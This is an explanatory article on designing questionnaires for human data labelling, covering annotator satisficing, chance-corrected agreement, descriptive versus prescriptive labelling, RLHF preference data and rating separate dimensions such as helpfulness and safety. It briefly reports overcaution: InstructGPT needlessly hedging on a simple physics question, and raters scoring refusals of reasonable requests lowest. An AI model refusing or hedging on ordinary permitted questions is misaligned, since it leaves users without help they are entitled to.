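# Designing questionnaires for human labelling: separate dimensions, examples, definitions and annotator consistency

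## How a labelling questionnaire turns judgements into training data

Data labelling means attaching answers to examples so that a machine-learning system can learn from them. For instance, a person might record whether a photograph shows a bicycle, whether a post is offensive, or which of two chatbot replies is better. The people who do this work are called annotators, and each thing they judge, such as a post or a reply, is called an item. An annotator usually works at a screen that shows the item, one or more questions about it, a fixed set of answers and some instructions. Together these make up the instrument, which is in effect a questionnaire.

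Some annotators are specialists, such as doctors who mark up medical images, but many are crowdworkers who do small paid tasks through platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. In *Quality aspects of annotated data*, Beck (2023) reviewed the research and found that most questionnaire design decisions had no established best practice, so researchers often chose details such as the number of answer options more or less arbitrarily.

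Even well-known datasets contain many wrong labels. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) lists estimated error rates of about 6% in the test portion of CoNLL-2003 (a standard dataset for teaching models to find names in text), about 6% in ImageNet (images), 24% in TACRED (relations between people and organisations), and up to 30% in GoEmotions (emotions in short comments). Researchers use such datasets to grade models as well as train them, so a wrong label can lower the score of a model that answered correctly.

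### From one answer to a trained model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether two common medicines are safe to take together. To evaluate the reply, the developer shows the exchange to three annotators and asks them a single yes-or-no question, "Is this a good answer?" Two say yes and one says no.

Standard training methods expect one label per item, so the developer has to pool the three answers, usually by majority vote. This reply therefore enters the dataset as a yes, with nothing to distinguish it from a reply that all three annotators liked. The Dawid–Skene model, from 1979, is a more careful method. It estimates how often each annotator answers yes when the right answer is no, and the reverse, and then weights their answers accordingly. Such models are rarely used. Klie and colleagues reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human labelling or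 checking, and found only three datasets whose makers reported pooling the answers with a statistical model of this kind.

Next the developer trains a model on the pooled labels. The simplest kind is a classifier, which sorts items into categories. Here it would take in the user's question and the chatbot's reply and output the probability that the label is yes. At first these probabilities are close to useless. The training procedure compares each one with the pooled label, slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that label more probable, and repeats this over thousands of items. The procedure never checks whether the label was right, so if annotators approved a dangerous reply, training pushes the classifier towards approving others like it.

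Chatbot developers often ask for a comparison instead. The annotator sees two replies to the same question about the medicines and picks the better one, and the record of that choice is a preference label. From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score. The common recipe turns the difference between two scores, r(A) and r(B), into a probability that an annotator would prefer reply A:

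P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two replies have equal scores, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers either one is 50%. A reply that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices that annotators actually made as probable as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce replies that score highly, so inconsistent choices by annotators can affect the chatbot by making the scores less reliable.

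All of this depends on the question, and "Is this a good answer?" is vague. The chatbot might tell the user, correctly and warmly, that the combination is safe, but give no dose limit and no advice on who should check with a pharmacist first. One annotator checks the central claim, finds it right and answers yes. Another notices the missing warning and answers no. A third doesn't know whether the claim is true but answers yes because the reply reads well. "Good" could mean accurate, complete, cautious, clear or polite, and annotators have to decide for themselves how to weigh these qualities and how good is good enough. They also have to decide whether to look anything up, and whether to give their own view or apply someone else's standard. The training data records only their yes or no, not how they reached it. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of how to evaluate long answers to clinical questions,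 had annotators rate correctness, relevance and the communication of risks separately. The reply above might score well on the first two and badly on the third.

### Why survey researchers treat labelling as a survey

Social scientists have studied for decades how people answer questionnaires. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position* that much of this research applies to labelling, because in both cases a person sees a stimulus and a question and chooses from a fixed set of answers. They give the example of the screen that OpenAI's annotators used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The screen looks much like a page of a web survey.

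Eckman and colleagues note that labelling also differs from surveys. A survey asks many different questions and then ends, whereas an annotator answers the same question about one item after another, often until they choose to stop. Surveys mostly ask people about themselves, while labelling mostly asks them to judge something else. A pollster wants to estimate what share of a population holds a view, while a model developer wants labels that can train a model to predict the labels of new items. Several of the paper's recommendations are hypotheses. For example, Eckman and colleagues knew of no research on the wording and reading level of labelling instructions, but expected survey findings to apply there too.

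Survey researchers divide answering a question into four steps. For the medicines reply, the annotator first has to understand the question, including what "good" is supposed to mean. They then recall what they know about the two medicines, combine that with what they have just read to form a judgement, and finally fit the judgement to one of the options. Each step can go wrong. For example, an annotator who finds the reply accurate but lacking in detail completes the first three steps, then finds that neither yes nor no fits.

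The steps also take effort, which people reduce by giving answers that are merely good enough. Survey researchers call this satisficing. The idea goes back at least to *Satisficing* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987), which examined whether respondents settle for a satisfactory answer when the best one would demand too much thought or motivation. *Question and Questionnaire Design* (Krosnick and Presser, 2009) distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, the respondent goes through all four steps carelessly and takes the first acceptable answer, like an annotator who skims the reply, notices nothing alarming and clicks yes. In the strong form, the respondent skips recall and judgement altogether, and either picks an answer that the question's wording makes easy to defend or answers at random. A question like "Is this a good answer?" invites two habits that survey researchers often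 see, acquiescence (saying yes whatever the question) and straightlining (choosing the option in the same position every time).

Krosnick and Presser name three things that make satisficing more likely: a difficult task, a respondent with little ability or practice in it, and low motivation. A crowdworker without medical training who is checking claims about medicines, and has already labelled two hundred items that evening, has all three problems. Some researchers include motivation in their mathematical models. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats an annotator's commitment as a level that the annotator chooses, and assumes that the quality of their work varies randomly around it.

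Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how much annotators avoid effort in a study of 2,784 people. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had extracted from it, and marked the figure correct or incorrect. A randomly chosen half also had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure incorrect. These annotators marked fewer figures as incorrect and missed more wrong ones, as satisficing theory predicts. The effect was weak, though, and it did not make the labels worse overall, because these annotators also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other half, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for annotators' characteristics. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference either, which Beck and colleagues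 take as a sign that most people were already trying. Annotators do tend to avoid an answer that requires extra work, then, but it would be wrong to assume that the typical annotator makes little effort.

### Agreement, and agreement beyond chance

Developers rarely know the right label for every item, but they can check whether different people give the same item the same label. The obvious measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two annotators match. It is easy to compute but can be misleading, because two people who guess will also match some of the time, and very often if one label is much more common than the other.

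Chance-corrected agreement removes the matches that guessing would produce. The best-known version is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960 for two annotators and a set of categories. Suppose annotators A and B each answer "Is this a good answer?" for the same 100 replies:

| | B answers yes | B answers no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A answers yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A answers no | 10 | 60 | 70 |
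| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They match on 20 + 60 = 80 replies, so observed agreement is 0.80. To find the agreement expected by chance, imagine that each annotator keeps their overall rate of yes answers but scatters them over the replies at random. Both would then say yes on 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of the replies and both would say no on 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 of them, which makes 0.58 in all. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the annotators actually covered:

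κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

The 80% agreement is about halfway between chance agreement and perfect agreement. Raw agreement and kappa can differ far more than this. If A and B both answered no on 90 replies, and each answered yes on a different five, they would agree 90% of the time, but kappa would be slightly below zero because they never both judged the same reply good.

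Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators and with missing answers, and on an ordered scale it can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

The thresholds for a good value are conventions. One popular scale calls a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate". Klaus Krippendorff, after whom alpha is named, regarded labels with an alpha below 0.667 as unreliable and wanted at least 0.8 before drawing firm conclusions. Klie and colleagues list several such thresholds and warn that all of them are arbitrary and have no theoretical basis.

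### The same answer again, and the right answer

Kappa and alpha measure reliability, which is whether repeating the labelling would give the same answer, either from a different annotator or from the same annotator on another day. Validity is whether the answer measures what the designer meant to measure. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, summarise it as "Label reflects concept?" A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable but wrong, and a group of annotators can likewise agree on the wrong label.

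*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits the error in a label into parts caused by the item, the annotator's lasting tendencies, and momentary conditions such as tiredness or distraction. Errors specific to one annotator or one moment tend to show up as disagreement. If an item misleads all annotators in the same direction, the error causes no disagreement, so agreement statistics won't detect it.

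This happened with one of the emissions tables in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. The suggested figure was correct, but seeing that required knowing the difference between two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Only 21% of annotators got it right, and the other 79% made the same mistake. Two annotators drawn at random from all the participants would agree about two-thirds of the time, nearly always on the wrong answer. A majority vote among three random annotators would record the wrong label about 89% of the time, and adding more annotators would make the wrong label even more likely. Beck and colleagues add that agreement is especially likely to make labels look more accurate than they are when all the annotators have seen the same AI suggestion, because it biases them in the same direction.

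Shared shortcuts have a similar effect. If two annotators who know nothing about medicines both answer yes to every fluent, confident reply and no to the rest, their kappa will be close to 1, but their labels will measure fluency. *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures* reports an experiment that randomly assigned students and paid respondents to survey formats of presumably different difficulty. It found that effort-saving answers made the data look more reliable and valid than they were. Reliability there meant how consistently one person answered related questions, so the result applies to agreement between annotators only by analogy.

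Klie and colleagues point out that low agreement does not automatically mean bad labels, because some tasks have no single right answer. The annotator who wanted a dose limit and the annotator who checked only the central claim could disagree about every reply of that kind, even if each applied their own standard consistently. The dataset would then hold two different measurements in one column, and the developer could not tell from the kappa between them whether the annotators had used different standards or been careless.

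## Deciding whose standard the labels should record

To interpret a disagreement between two annotators, a developer needs to know what they were asked to do. If they were giving personal opinions of the medicines reply, both labels may be right. If they were applying the developer's rule, one of them has made a mistake or the rule is unclear. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that before labelling starts, dataset makers should choose between descriptive labelling, in which annotators give their own views, and prescriptive labelling, in which they apply a standard set by the designer.

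### What each kind of label is for

Descriptive labelling works like a survey. It suits a researcher who wants to know which people find which posts hateful, or a developer who wants to predict how different users will react. For example, Röttger and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators who were not Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. But the designer has to say whose views the labels represent and then recruit enough of those people, which could take dozens or hundreds of annotators per item. One project collected ratings from 641 people but could cover only 15 posts. Reducing the answers to a majority vote would throw away the differences the designer wanted to record.

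Prescriptive labelling suits a social media company that removes posts under its own policy, because the company needs labels that follow the policy whatever the annotators think of it. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators that leaked in 2021 ran to 300 pages. When annotators disagree, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap. Outsiders can also read the standard and object to it. But no guidelines cover every case, so annotators still have to use some judgement.

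A project that doesn't choose between the two approaches ends up with labels that serve neither purpose. Röttger and colleagues found that two of the 11 English-language datasets of hate speech and other abuse they examined fitted neither approach. Annotators for one of these used 11 detailed criteria, which looks prescriptive, but one criterion was whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, and they had to decide for themselves what was problematic. A classifier trained on labels like these learns an unknown mix of the official rule and the annotators' opinions.

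### What detailed guidelines did to agreement

To show how much the choice matters, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 UK crowdworkers to three groups, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, in the same order.

The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and read that the researchers wanted their own opinions. The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a link to detailed guidelines. A control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but had only a short definition of hate speech as abusive content that targets a protected group or its members. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and handles more than two annotators.

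| Group | What annotators had to go on | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Their own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The kappas are low because one label was much more common than the other, so annotators in the descriptive group would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance.

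The control group had a prescriptive question and a one-sentence definition, yet its members agreed with each other no more than people giving their personal opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. The control group's members seem to have mostly fallen back on their own views. A designer who writes "according to the definition below" may therefore believe that the labels are prescriptive when in practice they are descriptive.

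There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. The researchers picked posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, so the figures describe contentious posts rather than a typical sample. The prescriptive group's prompt also told people to disregard their own feelings, while the control group's did not. That instruction probably had less effect than the detailed guidelines, but the experiment can't separate the two.

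The experiment also can't show that the guided labels were valid, because it measured only agreement. The published figures imply that at least a third of the guided answers differed from the earlier majority label. Agreement of 93.7% with a kappa of 0.78 is possible only if the group gave one of the two labels about 83% of the time, whereas the earlier annotators' majority votes had split the posts evenly, 100 to 100. Neither set of labels is the truth, and a high kappa doesn't show which to choose. To check the validity of prescriptive labels, a designer has to test whether annotators followed the guidelines correctly and also whether the guidelines express what the designer wanted.

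### Two early chatbot projects

In 2022 two AI companies published detailed accounts of how they collected preference labels for chatbots, and they had made nearly opposite choices.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". Annotators chatted with a model and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers wanted to test a training method, not to define the two words. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as useful as a smaller dataset with more checking. They chose annotators for the quality of their writing and did not test whether the annotators' choices agreed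 with anyone else's. When the researchers later labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

Bai and colleagues did, however, tell the annotators that "lying isn't helpful", discuss difficult cases with regular annotators in a shared chat channel, and link to a page of worked examples. The page included the advice that helping someone with a difficult personal situation might involve empathy, while a practical question needs a concise answer.

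OpenAI relied much more on written rules for InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, partly for how well they agreed with the researchers in a screening test. The instructions for the final evaluations defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless", with examples of each and rules for when they conflicted. Truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first. Contractors could rate a more helpful output higher only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medical advice.

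Suppose one reply about the two medicines is clear and thorough but slightly misstates the dose limit, and another is terse but correct. Under those instructions, annotators should prefer the terse reply. When collecting the training labels, however, OpenAI had told annotators to put helpfulness first, so they could have preferred the thorough one. An annotator who followed both sets of instructions could therefore give opposite labels. Ouyang and colleagues explain that putting harmlessness first in training would have meant deciding when a model should refuse a request, which they left to later work.

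They also dropped a question about whether an output was "potentially harmful", because annotators had to speculate too much about how people would use the output. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

Written instructions can have side effects. InstructGPT tended to hedge. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it hedged because they had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows. They also acknowledge that the model reflects the preferences of the researchers who wrote the instructions, as well as those of the annotators.

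InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Anthropic's figure of 63% measures agreement between crowdworkers and researchers, on different items, so we can't tell from the two papers whether the instructions explain the gap or which approach works better.

### What the companies have disclosed since

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human preference labels for helpfulness but replaced crowdworkers' judgements of harmlessness with those of an AI model. The model judged by a written list of principles, so the standard for harmlessness became prescriptive.

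OpenAI published its standard in 2024 as the Model Spec, a long public document on how its models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* says the company intended it as guidelines for researchers and "AI trainers" who work on human feedback. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a short instruction such as "be helpful and safe" isn't enough, because its meaning depends on context and value judgements, and people can't debate where a boundary should lie if nobody has written it down. OpenAI adds that its staff often reached consensus once they had described the trade-offs precisely. The Spec deliberately leaves out training details, so readers can't tell from it how closely annotators' current instructions follow it.

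OpenAI has also used descriptive labelling to check this prescriptive standard. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four replies to each of several contentious prompts by their own preference. A model ranked the same replies according to the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed the Spec in response to some of these disagreements and put off or rejected other changes. The 80% figure is rough because it depends on how the model interpreted the Spec, and the model had already been trained partly on human preference data.

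### One word, several readings

Annotators sometimes disagree because they have understood the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Suppose a user has already taken both medicines and is frightened. One reply explains how the two drugs interact, another calms the user, and a third tells them to phone a pharmacist and what to say. All three annotators might agree completely about how informative, comforting and practical each reply is, and still choose different replies as the most helpful.

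Plainer words cause the same trouble. Ehud Reiter's *Human eval* describes attempts by several research teams to reproduce earlier evaluations of computer-written text. In one, the system had defined "etchplain" as "see etchplain", and annotators disagreed about whether this was fluent. In another, annotators had to count redundancies, and it was unclear whether a repeated phrase such as "low price range" counted as one, two or three.

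Asking the same question twice won't reveal that annotators read it differently. If the three annotators label the frightened user's replies again a month later, each will probably apply the same reading and pick the same winner. Their within-annotator consistency would then be perfect, and the developer may conclude that they have stable but different preferences. The developer might then build a chatbot that adapts to each user, which could make sense if people really wanted different things, but here the developer needs to fix the question.

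The most direct way to find out how annotators interpret a question is to ask them. In a cognitive interview, a method from survey research, an annotator labels a few items while explaining their thinking, and an interviewer asks what they took "helpful" to mean and what would have changed their answer. A few interviews can reveal an interpretation the designer never considered, including one that every annotator shares, but they can't show how common each interpretation is.

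With more data, the designer can look for what psychologists call differential item functioning, where a question works differently for different groups. The designer compares annotators from two groups who call replies helpful equally often overall, then looks at one type of reply, such as warm replies that contain little information. If 80% of one group call these helpful and only 40% of the other do, the groups are probably using the word differently. A related method, cross-group factor analysis, checks whether ratings of several related qualities correlate in the same way in each group. Both methods need records of who gave each answer, and they can miss differences that cut across the chosen groups. Neither method shows how the groups' readings differ, so interviews are still useful afterwards.

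Another option is to collect reasons along with choices. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from OpenAI's 2025 survey, participants also rated criteria for what a good reply should do or avoid, and could add their own. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral or religious commentary unless asked, and another was to include the relevant Islamic context. Such criteria explain only part of people's choices. When the researchers used them to score new replies, the higher-scoring of two replies matched a given person's preference only a little over 60% of the time.

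### Whether to force a single standard

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for one correct label. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked people which medical relationship a sentence expressed. One sentence reported that patients with kidney failure who received gadolinium agents (used in medical scans) showed signs of a particular disease. Some annotators said that the agents caused the disease and others called it a side effect, and both readings are reasonable. Aroyo and Welty argue that more precise guidelines remove disagreement without improving quality, because they force annotators into choices that they may not think valid. They cite guidelines under which a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from" the nation's capital had to be labelled as placing her in the capital. Annotators who followed those guidelines would agree on a label that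 contradicts the obvious reading.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) distinguishes errors, such as slips of attention, from plausible variation, where an item is ambiguous or has more than one right answer. A majority vote is reasonable for "Does this image contain a bird?" but often not for "Is this comment toxic?" Plank wants dataset makers to publish each annotator's answers as well as the pooled label, but acknowledges that separating errors from real variation is an unsolved problem. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025 and criticise the field for still treating disagreement as technical noise.

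These arguments are strong when the aim is to record what people think or what a text could mean, but weaker when a system has to act. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the chatbot either helps or refuses, and a record of how opinion divides doesn't determine which it should do. OpenAI's Model Spec makes refusal in this case a fixed rule that no user can override, but it lets users override the default against abuse by asking the model to insult them. A developer could divide labels the same way, using prescriptive labels for the fixed rules and descriptive ones for matters such as tone, where users can reasonably want different things.

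Someone has to choose the single standard that annotators apply, and high agreement among annotators doesn't make that choice fair. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, the views of annotators from that group might deserve more weight. A developer can consult people about the standard, as OpenAI did, and then ask annotators to apply the result.

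### Making the choice

1. Write down what the labels are for. If the system must treat the same case in the same way for everyone, use prescriptive labelling. If the aim is to learn or predict what people think, use descriptive labelling.
2. For descriptive labels, decide whose views they should represent, recruit enough of those people, ask "Do you personally…", and keep every individual answer.
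3. For prescriptive labels, decide who sets the standard and who can challenge it. Write detailed guidelines that say which aim wins when two conflict, and investigate disagreements as possible gaps in them.
4. If the project needs both, ask two separate questions and store the answers separately.
5. Before labelling begins, ask several annotators from different backgrounds to explain what they think the key words mean. Rewrite the question if their readings differ from the intended one.

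## Asking about one dimension at a time

Survey researchers call a question such as "Is this reply accurate and easy to follow?" double-barrelled because it asks about two things but allows only one answer. An annotator who finds the reply accurate but confusing has no correct option. A "no" in the data could mean that the reply was inaccurate, hard to follow or both.

The word "and" makes that example easy to spot, but the description of an answer option can be double-barrelled too. *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset of rated chatbot replies from the chip company Nvidia, had a scale for "correctness". The lowest score covered replies whose information was all false, but also replies that were irrelevant or never attempted the task. An annotator who reads a true but irrelevant reply has to guess which part of the description counts. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark for language models, tries to avoid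 this problem by requiring each item in a scoring checklist to test exactly one aspect of an answer.

The same rule can be applied to the medicines reply. In place of "Is this a good answer?", the developer could ask about three dimensions:

- **Accuracy:** Is every factual claim in the reply correct?
- **Usefulness:** Does the reply answer the question that the user asked?
- **Safety:** Could a user who followed the reply come to harm?

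The reply that correctly called the drug combination safe but gave no dose limit would probably get a yes to all three questions, and the third yes counts against it. The annotator who checked the central claim and the one who noticed the missing warning no longer have to disagree, because their observations are recorded separately. Splitting the question doesn't help the annotator who had no idea whether the claim was true. That person needs a reference source or an "I don't know" option, or the developer needs a pharmacist to do the labelling.

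### The weights behind an overall verdict

An annotator who gives one overall verdict has to decide how much each quality matters. Suppose two annotators compare a thorough reply that omits the dose limit with a terse one that includes it, and would agree on each reply's scores out of five for usefulness, safety and accuracy. One annotator weights usefulness at 60% and safety and accuracy at 20% each. The other weights safety at 50%, usefulness at 30% and accuracy at 20%.

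| | Accuracy | Usefulness | Safety | Total, usefulness weighted most | Total, safety weighted most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough reply | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Terse reply | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3.6 | 4.2 |

Annotators who agree on every quality of two replies can still prefer different ones because they weigh those qualities differently. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT addressed this by specifying which quality should take priority, but many projects let annotators decide.

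Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, estimated how much weight crowdworkers give to different kinds of error when they judge a text as a whole. One group rated the overall quality of 900 texts, mostly written by language models, from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors, and misrepresenting information in the request, had much smaller effects. Harmful content had no measurable effect, but fewer than 1% of the texts contained any, so this doesn't show that people ignore it.

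A reward model trained on such scores would learn to penalise factual errors only lightly, even though nobody chose that weighting. Overall ratings can also weight dimensions unevenly in less obvious tasks. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had eight annotators rate the overall similarity of 90 pairs of chatbot replies, and then rate similarity of meaning and similarity of form separately. Overall ratings followed meaning (partial correlation 0.71, controlling for form) much more closely than form (0.33, controlling for meaning).

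### The halo effect

Even when each dimension has its own question, an annotator's judgement of one can affect their rating of another. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that army officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique, leadership and character correlated more strongly than seemed plausible. Officers who admired a man in general tended to rate him highly on everything, which Thorndike called a halo. In the same way, an annotator who likes the warm tone of the medicines reply may also rate it as more accurate.

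Hosking and colleagues found a halo effect, in which a bad impression on one dimension affects ratings on others. They paired some outputs with one the same model had written for a different request. Answering the wrong request doesn't make a text less factual, and the instructions told annotators to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. Annotators rightly marked the misplaced texts as less relevant, but they also marked them as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions. They did not report more repetition or formatting errors, so the effect was limited to some dimensions.

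A confident tone has the opposite effect. The same researchers gave models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure, collected ratings of 1,500 outputs, and checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them when the text sounded confident. In the hesitant texts, crowdworkers reported more factual errors than in texts written without a tone instruction, while the researchers found fewer.

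Asking these crowdworkers a specific question about factual errors was not enough to stop tone from affecting their judgments of accuracy. They answered it alongside questions about other errors, so it is unclear whether a completely separate task would have helped.

### Rating together or in separate tasks

Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, compared the two arrangements directly. They took 100 outputs from each of three text generators, which turn structured data, such as a restaurant's name and price range, into sentences. Three crowdworkers rated each output on three criteria:

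- **Informativeness:** Does the text give all the useful information in the data?
- **Naturalness:** Could a native speaker have produced it?
- **Quality:** How good is it overall, considering grammar, fluency, adequacy and other important factors?

In one setup, workers saw the data and the text and rated all three criteria in a single task. In the other, each criterion had its own task, and workers who judged naturalness did not see the data, because they didn't need it.

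The researchers ran both setups with three rating methods. The first was an ordinary six-point scale. The second, magnitude estimation, gave workers a reference sentence with a fixed score and asked them to score other sentences in proportion, so a sentence twice as good got twice the score. The third, the researchers' own method, also called RankME, had workers score the competing texts relative to one another as well, which produced a ranking.

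They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the texts rather than between the raters. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and values near 0 mean almost none. Each cell below gives agreement when workers rated the criteria together, then when they rated them in separate tasks.

| | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
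|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.07 → 0.12 | −0.03 → 0.27 | 0.11 → 0.42 |
| Quality | 0.02 → 0.41 | 0.22 → 0.60 | 0.10 → 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.93 → 0.78 | 0.59 → 0.79 | 0.72 → 0.82 |

When workers rated all three criteria together, their scores were highly correlated. Using separate tasks cut the correlations between naturalness and the other two criteria to very low levels, especially with magnitude estimation. Agreement rose in eight of the nine comparisons, but fell from 0.93 to 0.78 for informativeness on the ordinary scale.

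The researchers separated the tasks and hid the data at the same time, so it's unclear how much each change contributed to the improvement in naturalness. Workers who rated quality saw the data in both setups, and their agreement still rose sharply, so separating the tasks probably improves agreement by itself. But quality and informativeness stayed highly correlated even in separate tasks, which the researchers attributed to workers seeing the data for both. Workers asked about quality may have mostly checked whether the facts were there, in which case they agreed more because they were answering a narrower question.

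The scale results are mixed too. RankME was the only method that clearly ranked the three generators by quality, but magnitude estimation alone gave a clearer ranking for informativeness. No method clearly ranked them by naturalness. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) compared ranking with ordinary scales for summaries. Ranking gave reliable results in less working time for coherence, but it was less reliable for repetition. Annotators said the summaries were hard to rank on repetition because most of them avoided it well. Ranking therefore seems to work best when the items clearly differ on the dimension being judged.

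Novikova and colleagues also found that informativeness combined two dimensions. When they asked workers to tick whether a text left out information or added information that wasn't in the data, the generators ranked differently on the two questions. A chatbot developer would want to know which problem a model has, since omitting a dose limit and inventing one require different fixes.

### When helpfulness and safety conflict

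An overall verdict is hardest to give when a reply is good on one dimension because it is bad on another. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One reply refuses and mentions the legal risks, and the other gives a complete, well-organised answer. An annotator can easily say which reply is safer and which does more of what the user asked. If asked only which is better, the annotator has to decide how much weight to give safety and how much to give helpfulness.

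The researchers, at Peking University, had crowdworkers rank replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. For comparison, they collected a single overall preference on replies from the first round. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% on the overall preference. When researchers inspected a tenth of the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate ones and fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

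These are raw percentages on different questions. If chance agreement was 50% on each, as it would be for a balanced choice between two replies, then chance-corrected agreement was about 0.38 for helpfulness, 0.33 for safety and 0.23 for the overall preference. The correction makes the gap look larger, but Dai and colleagues don't report the chance rates. The approval figures have another weakness, because a researcher checking an overall preference also has to weigh helpfulness against safety and may weigh them differently from the crowdworker. All these figures come from one project, so the gap could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

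Separate labels still leave someone to decide the trade-off, but the developer can now do it openly. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model R on the helpfulness labels and a cost model C on the safety labels, with positive costs for harmful replies. They then trained the chatbot to maximise average R while keeping average C below a limit. In practice, the training procedure maximises

R − λC

and raises the weight λ when replies are too harmful or lowers it when they are safe enough. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable weight.

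Training on the overall preferences with a standard method made the chatbot notably more helpful, but improved its safety much less than the full Safe RLHF procedure did. This comparison doesn't show how much the labels alone contributed, because the training method also differed.

In *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a larger follow-up with a dataset of 166,800 pairs of replies, annotators labelled pairs both on separate dimensions and by overall preference. Across three chatbots, versions trained on separate labels beat the original on helpfulness in 87–88% of comparisons, against 81–84% for versions trained on overall preferences. On harmlessness, the figures were 87–94% against 86–89%. The versions trained on overall preferences again used a simpler training method, which may explain some of the difference. Annotators also saw suggested labels and analyses from GPT-4, which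 may have made their answers more alike.

The project's guidelines are a useful model, though. They define safety as independent of correctness, informativeness and following instructions. Their example is a reply that accurately explains how to make a bomb. It is more dangerous because it scores perfectly on the other three qualities.

### Correlated ratings may be real

Two ratings can be correlated without a halo effect. A chatbot that understands a question is likely to give an answer that is both more accurate and more useful, so a designer who forced the two ratings to be uncorrelated would make them less valid.

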